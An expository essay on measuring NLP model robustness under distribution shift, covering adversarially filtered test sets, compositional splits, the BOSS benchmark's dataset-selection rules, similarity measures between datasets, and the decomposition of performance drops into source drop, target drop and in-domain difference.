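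Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to cover the full range of language a task involves, have reliable labels, detect small differences between models, and discourage harmful social biases. Difficult items help with detecting differences. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. But they would make tests difficult through better data collection, using test data that still match the training distribution.

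*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough test of the selection problem. It uses AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random subsets of the training data, discards the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few easy examples are left. Phang and colleagues ran it on four datasets with each of 18 models as the adversary, then tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

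Filtering with a stronger adversary made the test sets harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test data, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of that is probably noise, because the scores on the filtered MNLI data were so close together that a few answers could reorder them. But noise would move models up as well as down, and no model's rank improved when it was tested on data filtered by its own pretrained version. All but the weakest models fell several places.

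The filtering also favoured examples that annotators disagreed on. MNLI and SNLI include five people's labels for each test example, and these people agreed less on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Combining several adversaries might reduce the unfairness to any one model, but it would not fix the bias towards disputed examples.

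There is less evidence on human-written items, because collecting them is expensive and few models have served as adversaries. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored around chance in ANLI's second and third rounds. RoBERTa, the adversary, scored well below chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, scored clearly above it. The workers had therefore found weaknesses that many models shared and some specific to RoBERTa. A low score in those rounds is decent evidence of a real weakness, but the rounds are poorly suited to comparing RoBERTa with other models.

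Bowman and Dahl suggest that a fairer way to use human attackers is to compare how hard it is for them to find valid errors in different systems. The success rates from AdversarialQA come close to such a comparison.

### From a failure to its cause

HANS, PAWS and contrast sets largely avoid the selection problem, because nobody chose their items by checking which ones a particular model got wrong. Failing them is good evidence of a specific weakness, but how much that weakness matters depends on how often the inputs that expose it occur. The 261 MNLI pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails are less than 0.1% of the training data, so getting every such pair wrong would hardly change an ordinary test score. A travel website, though, would constantly need to tell a flight from New York to Florida apart from one going the other way.

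Passing one of these test sets is weaker evidence than failing it. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", since no set of edits covers every way a model could go wrong.

The best argument for these sets is that they can reveal why a model fails. Natural shifts rarely do. Miller and colleagues, for example, could not explain the drop in performance on Reddit posts. The HANS results suggest a specific cause, which McCoy and colleagues tested by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT then did very well on HANS and slightly better on MNLI.

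BERT might simply have memorized the patterns in the added data, so McCoy and colleagues also tested it on patterns they had left out. It handled several of these, but got 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow, probably because it had learned from the passives still in the data that the answer was always "no". The added data also improved BERT's scores on another team's sentences about comparisons, especially short ones.

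Kaushik and colleagues found more direct evidence that such weaknesses matter on natural text. They trained BERT on a mixture of original and revised IMDb reviews and compared it with BERT trained on the same number of original reviews. Training on the mixture raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

This benefit is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues cite image recognition research in which robustness to artificial changes gave models little or no robustness to natural ones. They found too little work on language models to say how closely the two kinds of robustness are related.

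### Splits that make ordinary data hard

A program can also make a hard test from an existing dataset by choosing which examples go into training and which into testing. This requires no new examples, and the choice need not depend on any model's mistakes.

Some of these test sets measure compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Yang and colleagues list CFQ as one such benchmark. Keysers and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020). The task is to translate questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, into database queries. A program generated the questions from known rules, so the researchers could list the parts of each one. They call the basic words and rules "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". A model might train on questions about who directed a film and whose sister produced one,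 then be tested on a question about whose sister directed one.

To measure how far the training and test data differ, they calculate a divergence:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training data, and qₖ is its share in the test data. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes D depend mainly on whether a test compound occurs in training at all, and less on how often.

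Suppose there are only two compounds, with shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in testing. D is 0.40 with α = 0.5, but only 0.15 with α = 0.1, because both compounds appear in training.

A maximum compound divergence split makes the compound divergence between training and test sets as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Three kinds of neural network scored above 95% on a random split of CFQ but averaged below 20% on these splits. Unfamiliar words can't explain the drop, since words are about equally common in the training and test sets. Accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose, which is stronger evidence than a single drop that compound divergence is responsible. However, the method requires knowing the rules behind every sentence, and nobody has these for tweets or news articles.

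For *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022), Godbole and Jia used a language model to estimate how probable each example in a set of ordinary text was, then put the more probable examples in the training set and the less probable ones in the test set. Compared with random splits, error rates nearly doubled on SNLI and rose by a third on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. The split depends on how unusual the text is, not on whether the model would answer correctly, and Godbole and Jia found that it did not unfairly penalize the language model used to create it. But text can be improbable because its subject is rare or because it is badly written, and models can reasonably be expected to handle only the first kind.

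## Choosing existing datasets by rule: the BOSS protocol

Godbole and Jia had a rule for choosing test examples within one dataset. Researchers who test a model on other datasets also need a way to choose them, because popular tasks have many public ones. Yuan and colleagues proposed three rules and used them to build BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets covering five tasks. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists BOSS among the suites for testing how well large models generalize.

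Yuan and colleagues found that many earlier benchmarks included several datasets with nearly the same distribution, and that many of the shifts barely challenged the model. Of the 25 earlier studies listed in their appendix, nine cover sentiment analysis, and six of those nine, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, used only reviews of films, businesses and products. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) used IMDb, SST-2 and Amazon's film and television reviews as OOD tests for one another, so even the subject hardly changed.

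The three rules are:

1. The ID dataset should be large and diverse, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. The OOD datasets should include at most one from each text source, and semantic similarity between datasets should be low.
3. Among the remaining candidates, those that cause the largest drop in performance get priority.

To measure semantic similarity, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a method for training a neural network to turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. They averaged the embeddings e(x) of the n texts in a dataset A to get its centroid:

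c_A = (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ)

The similarity of two datasets is the cosine of the angle between their centroids, multiplied by 100:

sim(A, B) = 100 × (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖)

A score of 100 means the centroids point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

### From seven sentiment datasets to four

The candidates for sentiment analysis were Amazon, DSC, DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp. Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon as the in-distribution dataset because it is large and its reviews cover 29 kinds of product. They cut the biggest product categories to 20,000 reviews each so that these would not dominate. They then kept only reviews with one, three or five stars, which gave three labels, and sampled 10,000 reviews per label for training.

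DSC also consists of Amazon reviews, so the second rule excluded it. IMDb and SST both consist of film reviews, and their similarity is 84.62, so only one of them could stay. Under the third rule, SST stayed because the Amazon-trained T5-large scored only 75.16 on it, compared with 92.69 on IMDb.

That left four candidates for three places. The model lost more than 40 points on DynaSent and SemEval but less than two on Yelp, so BOSS excludes Yelp.

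The same procedure produced the other four parts of BOSS. The number after each dataset in the table is the score of a model trained on that task's ID dataset.

| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon (product reviews), 90.94 | DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to fool a model), 47.38; SemEval (tweets), 49.90; SST (film reviews), 75.16 |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments (online comments), 87.15 | AdvCivil (altered comments), 57.47; Implicit Hate (tweets), 63.77; ToxiGen (machine-written statements), 68.83 |
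| Natural language inference | MNLI (ten genres of English), 89.40 | ANLI (pairs written to fool a model), 36.19; ContractNLI (contracts), 37.06; WANLI (pairs written by a model and revised by people), 63.32 |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD (Wikipedia), 79.89 | CoNLL (Reuters news), 69.10; E-NER (legal text), 48.01; WNUT (social media), 45.45 |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia), 93.14 | AdversarialQA (questions written to fool a model), 51.19; NewsQA (CNN articles), 63.77; SearchQA (quiz questions with search results), 37.47 |

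Yuan and colleagues used DeBERTa for named entity recognition because T5 did poorly at it. This task involves finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as people, organizations and places. The T5 model's size is unclear, because they attribute the same scores to T5-large when describing the dataset selection and to T5-base when comparing training methods.

Diversity sometimes outweighed size in the choice of ID dataset. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs and MNLI has 393,000, but Yuan and colleagues chose MNLI because SNLI's premises are all image captions. They also left out MNLI's mismatched test set because they considered it too similar to the matched one, which is consistent with ESIM's nearly identical scores on the two.

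### Exceptions to the similarity rule

The second rule has no fixed threshold. Yuan and colleagues excluded NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google queries, because its similarity to SQuAD was 73.50, but they admitted CoNLL, whose similarity to Few-NERD was 73.76. For natural language inference, they excluded SNLI at only 47.42. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, since scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. For the inference scores, for example, they compared only the premises, and they used a version of SimCSE trained without labelled data because the usual version was trained on inference datasets.

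A larger exception concerns datasets derived from the ID data. In three of the five tasks, BOSS includes the candidate that is *most* similar to the ID dataset:

| Dataset | ID dataset | Similarity | Score on ID data → score on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | SQuAD | 96.29 | 93.14 → 51.19 |
| AdvCivil | Civil Comments | 95.17 | 87.15 → 57.47 |
| WANLI | MNLI | 85.23 | 89.40 → 63.32 |

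Yuan and colleagues kept these datasets because a dataset built from the ID data, or modelled on it, will resemble it. They made AdvCivil themselves by inserting typos and distracting sentences into comments from Civil Comments. Three annotators then removed examples that no longer made sense or fitted their labels. For question answering, the similarity score covers only the passages, not the questions that people wrote to fool a model.

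These are good reasons to include the three datasets, but they also cast doubt on the similarity rule. If a dataset with a similarity of 96 can be a severe test, high similarity is a weak reason to exclude another. CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset, was excluded partly because its similarity to MNLI was 68.11, although the MNLI-trained model scored 63.40 on it, almost the same as on WANLI.

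Yuan and colleagues also did not apply the rule strictly between OOD datasets. They rejected AbuseAnalyzer, a collection of abusive posts, as too similar to Civil Comments (79.60), but included both Implicit Hate and ToxiGen in BOSS, although their similarity to each other is 79.79. If the aim is to avoid counting one shift twice, the similarity between two test sets matters at least as much as their similarity to the training data.

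Because of the third rule, the average drop on BOSS, like the one on WILDS, doesn't measure how much performance models typically lose. The rule's results also depend on the model used for selection. DynaSent was the hardest sentiment dataset for T5, but gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted without examples, scored lower on SemEval (68.33) than on DynaSent (74.46). BOSS's selection is still milder than AFLite's filtering, because BOSS keeps the easy examples in every dataset it admits.

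### Similarity is a poor guide to difficulty

The sentiment results give little evidence that a model does worse on datasets that are less similar to its training data. In the table, a rank of 1 means the highest similarity to Amazon or the highest score for the Amazon-trained model.

| Dataset | Similarity rank | Score rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DynaSent | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
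| Yelp | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IMDb | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SST | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SemEval | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n = 6 datasets, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 22) / (6 × 35) = 0.37

That is a weak relationship, and with six datasets even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. Most of the mismatch comes from DynaSent, which is closer to Amazon than IMDb is but has a score 45 points lower. Without DynaSent, the correlation is 0.90.

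The other tasks don't show a pattern in which similarity works well for ordinary datasets and fails only for those meant to fool models. The last column below leaves out the dataset that people wrote or altered to fool models (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI or AdversarialQA).

| Task | Datasets compared with the ID dataset | Rank correlation | Without the adversarial dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 6 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
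| Toxicity detection | 7 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| Natural language inference | 7 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Named entity recognition | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 (none to leave out) |
| Extractive question answering | 7 | −0.29 | −0.09 |

For question answering, the candidate least similar to SQuAD was SQuAD Shifts, which pools the four test sets that Miller and colleagues collected. Its similarity was only 42.83, yet the model scored 89.02 on it, higher than on any other candidate. Its Reddit and Amazon passages cover very different topics from Wikipedia articles, but its questions came from the same procedure as SQuAD's, which probably mattered more.

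Even the 0.90 for sentiment is doubtful, because IMDb and DSC both lack the difficult neutral label. Suppose the Amazon-trained model is right on 92.69% of SST's positive and negative sentences, the same as on IMDb, but on only 40% of the neutral ones. If a third of the sentences are neutral, its score will be

(92.69 + 92.69 + 40) / 3 = 75.1

which is almost exactly its actual score on SST. So the 17-point gap between the two film datasets could in principle come entirely from the missing label. Among the four OOD candidates that do have three labels, the rank correlation between similarity and score is −0.20.

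The similarity score can still show that two test sets cover much the same subject matter, as with IMDb and SST, and so help researchers avoid redundant tests. But it can't replace training a model and testing it.

### What a centroid leaves out

A centroid does not show how widely a dataset's texts are spread. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, half the texts in dataset A could have the embedding (1, 0) and half (0, 1), while every text in dataset B had (0.71, 0.71). A's centroid, (0.5, 0.5), would point in the same direction as B's, so the datasets would have a similarity of 100, even though A covers two subjects, B covers one, and no text in A is especially close to any text in B. This is a concern for a dataset like Amazon, whose reviews cover 29 kinds of product.

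The score also ignores the labels. If someone reversed every label in a copy of the Amazon dataset, the copy would still have a similarity of 100 to the original, but a good model would get nearly every example in the copy wrong.

Whether two datasets count as similar also depends on the measure. IMDb and SST are close by SimCSE, but Arora, Huang and He's word-based classifier could always tell IMDb apart from SST-2, a two-label version of SST. Both results can be right, because the classifier could use any systematic difference in wording, even one irrelevant to the task, whereas the SimCSE score mostly reflects what the texts are about on average.

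Other similarity measures might predict performance better. In *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2023) tested four of them on four tasks with three datasets each. For each task, they fine-tuned BERT on each dataset in turn and tested it on all three. To estimate similarity, they drew 20 training texts and 20 test texts at random and averaged over all 400 pairs.

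The measures were cosine similarity, Jensen–Shannon distance, Wasserstein distance and MAUVE, a measure designed to compare machine-written text with human text. Wasserstein distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Pokharel and Agrawal considered it the most promising because it correlated with performance in the expected direction for 10 of the 12 training datasets.

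But each of these correlations rests on only three points, one of which is the ID test set. Models usually do best on ID data, which usually resemble the training data most, so a correlation can have the right sign even if the measure is no use for comparing OOD datasets. A stricter test is whether the closer of the two OOD datasets also has the higher score. This holds in 7 of 12 cases for Wasserstein distance and in 6 of 11 (with one tie) for cosine similarity, which is about as good as guessing.

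The estimates also seem noisy. By Wasserstein distance, the IMDb training data were slightly closer to Yelp's test data than to IMDb's own. Some of the performance scores are suspicious too. BERT trained on IMDb had an accuracy of 17% on SST-2, where random guessing would give about 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues got 87.6% for the same pair of datasets with the same kind of model. A score so far below chance suggests that the positive and negative labels were swapped in one of the datasets, in which case the true accuracy would be 83%. The scores for the other pairs involving SST-2 are also between 16% and 21%.

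All four measures put IMDb's training data closer to Yelp than to SST-2, whereas BOSS's centroids put IMDb closer to SST than to Yelp. One possible reason is that IMDb and Yelp both consist of full reviews, while SST consists of single sentences. Whether two datasets count as close therefore depends on whether the measure is more sensitive to subject or to form. There is no single distance between language datasets for BOSS's approach to measure, although *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on an interpretable type of statistical model, describes the approach as a way to evaluate OOD distances between them.

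### Profiles that include the labels

One alternative is to report results separately for each kind of difference between training and test data. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) does this for eleven tasks in which the test data differs in topic, domain or language. Most of the tasks are about arguments, such as deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim.

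Their profile has four parts. For semantic separability, they embedded all the texts, had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without knowing which were for training, and checked how well the clusters matched the actual division into training and test data. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than chance. They also compared the average readability and length of the training and test texts. Finally, they measured how much the label shares differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

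KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where p and q are the shares of each label y in the two sets. It is 0 if the shares are identical. The table shows two parts of the profile for the seven English-only tasks, along with F1 scores for a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3.

| Task | What changes | Separability | Label divergence | ID score → OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two arguments is better | Topic | 78.6 | 0.1 | 89.0 → 78.4 |
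| Whether two arguments are similar | Topic | 75.8 | 0.4 | 78.4 → 75.4 |
| Whether an argument is for or against | Topic | 28.7 | 1.6 | 75.2 → 64.0 |
| Whether a sentence is relevant evidence | Topic | 56.3 | 7.1 | 80.6 → 77.3 |
| Sentiment of reviews | Type of product | 52.7 | 0.0 | 93.9 → 93.4 |
| Stance towards a claim or topic | Dataset | 86.7 | 70.8 | 63.3 → 29.6 |
| Entailment | Dataset | 40.4 | 12.8 | 95.4 → 55.6 |

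Across these tasks, the size of the drop has a rank correlation of −0.07 with separability and 0.79 with label divergence. Waldis and colleagues also link the largest drops to differences in the labels. BOSS's similarity score would miss such differences completely.

The correlation with label divergence is not strong evidence that the label shares themselves cause the drops. The two largest drops are on tasks that combine datasets from different teams, where the annotation rules and the style of the examples probably changed too. One of the three entailment datasets is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues designed to make a common shortcut fail. Without these two tasks, the correlation falls to 0.50, and only five tasks remain. The profile is probably most useful for finding differences to investigate before attributing a drop to unfamiliar text.

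### New features and changed correlations

A more formal approach is to distinguish test data that contain something new from test data in which familiar features go with different labels. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) call the first case diversity shift and the second correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both a feature and the label.

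Ye and colleagues start by separating features that determine the label from those that don't. In a review, an opinion about the product determines the sentiment, while the type of product does not. Let z be a feature of the second kind, with probability p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data. Let S be the set of such features that occur in only one of the datasets, and T the set of those that occur in both. Then

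diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both are between 0 and 1. For features that fall into separate categories, the integrals become sums. Suppose half the training texts mention kitchens and the other half mention prices. In the test data, half the texts have hashtags and half mention prices. Kitchens and hashtags each occur in only one dataset, so the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Now suppose 80% of the texts about prices are positive in the training data, but only 40% in the test data. The correlation shift is

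½ × √(0.5 × 0.5) × (|0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6|) = 0.2

In practice, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to predict which dataset an example came from, given its input and label. The network has to learn features whose relationship to the label differs between datasets, as well as features that are new. They then estimate how common each feature is in the two datasets and calculate the two shifts from these estimates. Unlike a comparison of centroids, this method would detect reversed labels.

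The datasets in OoD-Bench contain images, and most have mainly one kind of shift. The method can also detect differences that people would miss. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet's labelled photos, looks virtually the same as the original, but Ye and colleagues found a non-trivial correlation shift between the two. This shift may help explain why models do worse on ImageNet-V2.

The method's definitions assume that each label is equally common in both datasets and that the labelling rule stays the same. Researchers applying the method to text can meet the first assumption by reweighting examples. Reweighting can't fix a difference in annotation rules, so concept shift might show up in the estimate as correlation shift.

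The formula can also understate a shortcut that is rare in training. In about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs, the hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, and 89% of those pairs are entailments. In HANS, every pair has this feature, and half are entailments. If word overlap is the only feature considered, and the different label shares are ignored, the correlation shift is only

½ × √(0.006 × 1) × (0.39 + 0.39) ≈ 0.03

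The diversity shift is about 0.50, because the other 99.4% of MNLI pairs have no counterpart in HANS. By these numbers, HANS would look like a test of unfamiliar inputs, although BERT failed it because of a spurious correlation. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in the training data, but a model can learn a shortcut from a few thousand examples and apply it to every test item.

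## Telling lost robustness from a harder test set

Measures of how two datasets differ don't reveal whether one of them is simply harder. Calderon and colleagues argue that a fall in score mixes the difficulty of the new text with the model's failure to carry its skill over. Separating the two takes three scores:

- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain.
- ST is the score of that same model on the target domain.
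- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain.

The source drop (SD), the target drop (TD) and the in-domain difference (IDD) are the gaps between them:

SD = SS − ST

TD = TT − ST

IDD = SS − TT

Subtracting TT from the first gap and adding it back shows how the three are related:

SD = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST) = IDD + TD

IDD compares two models, each tested on the domain it was trained on, so it can't reflect a failure to generalize. If both models are of the same kind and had the same amount of training data, a positive IDD suggests that the target domain is harder.

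### Four scenarios

In a thought experiment by Calderon and colleagues, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, while one trained on C would score only 70 on C but 85 on both A and B. Each shift has two drops, one measured from the model's score on its home domain and the other from the score of a model trained on the target domain. Each drop can be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios.

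| Shift | SS | ST | TT | SD | TD | IDD | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
| C → A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C → B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | −10 | No Challenge |

The Unobserved scenario is the easiest to miss because the score goes up. Nobody would suspect a problem without training a second model on A.

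A negative target drop looks odd, since training on the target should help. Noise is part of the explanation. Calderon and colleagues also give the example of a model trained on elementary maths problems and tested on graduate ones. It may solve the few warm-up questions in the test, while a model trained only on graduate problems learns nothing because they are too hard. That would be an Observed shift, and going from graduate problems to elementary ones would be No Challenge.

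Arora, Huang and He's results on movie reviews show how test-set difficulty can exaggerate a difference in robustness. Their SST-2 model lost 1.8 points on IMDb and their IMDb model lost 6.3 on SST-2, but the target drops are 3.5 and 4.6 points, respectively. Most of the gap between the source drops arises because SST-2 is 1.7 points harder than IMDb, which shrinks the SST-2 model's source drop and enlarges the IMDb model's.

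The average drop over the two directions is 4.05 points by either measure. The two measures agree on average whenever researchers use every domain as both source and target, because SS and TT then have the same average and IDD averages to zero. Differences in difficulty can't cancel out like this in a benchmark like BOSS, which has only one training set per task.

### Results on seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark in which every domain has training data. It covers seven tasks with five or six domains each, and all domains within a task have the same number of training examples. In the classification tasks, each label is equally common in every domain. Most shifts are changes of topic, such as from book reviews to reviews of beauty products. The study covers 21 models (12 fine-tuned and nine prompted) and more than 14,000 shifts, counting variations in training data and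 set-up.

The drops depend heavily on the task. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model judges opinions on particular features of a product or service, RoBERTa-large lost 23.9 points on average and DeBERTa-large lost 21.8. In question answering, they lost 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives averages over the fine-tuned models. Its last column is R², the share of the variation in source drops that a linear fit on IDD explains.

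| Task | Average drop | Worst SD | Worst TD | R² of IDD and SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 36.05 | 36.55 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment analysis | 3.45 | 13.23 | 17.05 | 0.34 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 7.14 | 5.12 | 0.83 |
| Writing titles for reviews | 1.24 | 6.94 | 4.88 | 0.92 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 0.93 | 4.81 | 2.49 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 6.76 | 4.52 | 0.75 |
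| Writing questions | 0.17 | 4.55 | 1.21 | 0.96 |

(The three writing tasks use BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference text. The other tasks use F1, so a point does not mean the same thing throughout the table.)

In five of the seven tasks, IDD accounts for at least three quarters of the variation in source drops. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often results from moving to a harder domain.

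This relationship arises partly because SS is part of both IDD and SD. Suppose SS, TT and ST were unrelated random numbers, each with variance v. IDD and SD would both have variance 2v and their covariance would be v, so their correlation would be v/2v = 0.5 and R² would be 0.25. The five high values are far above 0.25, but the value for aspect-based sentiment is not. R² can also be high when the target drop is large. If the target drop were exactly 20 points for every shift, IDD would explain all the variation in SD.

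IDD explains the least in the two tasks where models lose the most. Those are also the only two tasks whose domains come from separate datasets. The sentiment task adds airline reviews to Amazon's, and the aspect-based task combines several collections, whereas the other five tasks each divide a single dataset. The "harder domain" explanation therefore works best for shifts that reduce robustness only slightly, and is a weaker reason to dismiss the big drops when a model moves to another team's data.

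The results do support using TD when only a few shifts are available. In inference, for example, the score on a new domain has a rank correlation of 0.82 with TT but −0.28 with SS, so it depends much more on which domain the model is tested on than on how well it did at home. If SS and TT have the same variance, then

Var(SD) − Var(TD) = 2 × [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

so TD varies less whenever ST follows TT more closely than it follows SS. In inference, the standard deviation of TD was 1.29 points, compared with 3.06 for SD. A handful of target drops will usually land closer to the true average than a handful of source drops.

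Classic shifts were the most common kind for fine-tuned models, and made up more than half of shifts in most tasks. Calderon and colleagues tested whether the scenarios could have arisen by chance. They assumed that if the shift had no effect, all six orders of SS, ST and TT would be equally likely. This is questionable, because if domains differ in difficulty but models transfer perfectly, ST and TT will be nearly equal and SS will be well above or below both, which makes each scenario about 25% likely. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a significant result. But a share above 50% for Classic shifts is well above what either assumption predicts, so the fine-tuned models probably did lose some robustness.

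Calderon and colleagues also compared the drops with a measure of how different two domains' vocabularies are. They took the word frequencies p and q in the two domains, restricted to the 10,000 most common words and without words like "the", and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

For fine-tuned models, this had a higher correlation with TD than with SD in all seven tasks. The difference was large for sentiment analysis (0.73 compared with 0.43) and title writing (0.38 compared with 0.09), but negligible for aspect-based sentiment (0.54 compared with 0.53). In the other four tasks, even the correlation with TD was below 0.2. Unfamiliar vocabulary can make a model fall short of what is achievable, but it has no particular connection with how hard the target is, which may partly explain why similarity was such a poor guide to scores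 on BOSS's candidate datasets.

Larger models generally had smaller drops, especially in classification. More training data raised scores on both the original domain and new ones, but it didn't reliably narrow the gap between them, and in title writing and summarization the gap grew. The worst drops are less dependable than the averages because the lowest score on a new domain kept fluctuating considerably during training, even after the average had settled. A worst drop therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

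### Should a benchmark look for large drops?

Yuan and colleagues prioritized datasets that caused the largest drop so that BOSS would remain challenging as models improve. Calderon and colleagues object that such tests make models look more fragile than they are. With a single training set, SS is fixed, so choosing the largest SD means choosing the lowest ST, whatever the reason for the low score. Under this rule, B and C in the thought experiment would be equally good tests. If the model scored one point lower on C, the rule would select C, even though the model does better there than one trained on the target.

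The argument for hard datasets is also good. A benchmark meant to compare training methods needs room for them to differ. On the question-answering shifts, a method that eliminated RoBERTa-large's average drop would gain 0.3 points, which noise could easily hide. Yuan and colleagues also worried about the opposite mistake, where easy shifts lead researchers to overestimate robustness.

TD isn't always available either. It requires enough labelled target data to train a model, and a company that had such data for its tweets could use that model instead. AdvCivil, the set of altered comments in BOSS, has 823 examples and no training set. Someone who uses a review classifier on tweets also experiences the whole source drop, whatever caused it.

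BOSS can show which of several models performs best on difficult data, but not how much performance typically drops under distribution shift. The small drops that Calderon and colleagues found are typical only of changes of topic with consistent labelling. They acknowledge that more complex shifts should cause larger losses.

Where the data exist, selecting by target drop (TD) would be a reasonable compromise. It would keep a benchmark demanding without favouring text just because it is difficult. It would also include shifts that source drop (SD) misses, such as the Amazon clothing reviews that Koh and colleagues tested, where SD was 0.2 points and TD was 7.8.

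*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), one of BOSS's inference datasets, shows both why TD is useful and how it can mislead. It pairs non-disclosure agreements with statements such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", and the task is to decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Koreeda and Manning's system, built on BERT-large and trained on such contracts, was right 87.5% of the time. The T5 model that Yuan and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 89.40 on MNLI and 37.06 on the contracts. The comparison is rough because the two systems are quite different, but it gives a TD of about 50 points and an IDD of about 2. The small IDD suggests that contracts aren't much harder than MNLI for a model trained on them.

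However, the dataset uses the same 17 statements for every contract. Koreeda and Manning found that giving each statement its most common label, without reading the contract, would be right 67.4% of the time. A model could therefore gain about 30 of the 50 points just by learning the usual answers. TD is sometimes unfair because it counts whatever a model can learn from target data as something a robust model should get right without that data.

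### Differences in labelling

Label balance can affect both the source drop and the target drop. In their main question-answering experiments, Calderon and colleagues kept the share of questions with no answer in the passage at 20% in every domain. They then restored each domain's original share, which ranged from 5% to 40%. RoBERTa-large's average drop barely changed, from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. RoBERTa-base's worst target drop rose from 5.0 to 24.4.

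Their explanation is that unanswerable questions are usually harder, so the domains now differed more in difficulty, and shifts to easier domains offset shifts to harder ones in the average. That accounts for the larger source drops. The larger target drops probably also have another cause. A model trained on a domain learns how often to answer "no answer" there, while a model trained elsewhere has learned the wrong rate for that domain.

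Differences in annotation rules cause a similar problem. Suppose 10% of a set of tweets are sarcastic, and its annotators labeled sarcasm as neutral, while the annotators of the training data labeled it as negative. A model that learned the training data's rule perfectly would score 100 on test data from its own domain and 90 on the tweets. A model trained on the tweets would score 100 on them. SD and TD would both be 10 points and IDD would be zero, which looks like a pure loss of robustness, even though the model's only errors come from the different labeling rule.

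Researchers can introduce such differences themselves when they convert datasets to a common set of labels. Yuan and colleagues counted three-star Amazon reviews as neutral. For SST, whose film-review sentences have sentiment scores between 0 and 1, they divided the range into five equal parts and counted the middle one as neutral. Some of SemEval's tweets were already labeled neutral. A three-star review might praise a phone's screen and complain about its battery, while a neutral tweet might express no opinion. It isn't obvious that a model should put both in the same category.

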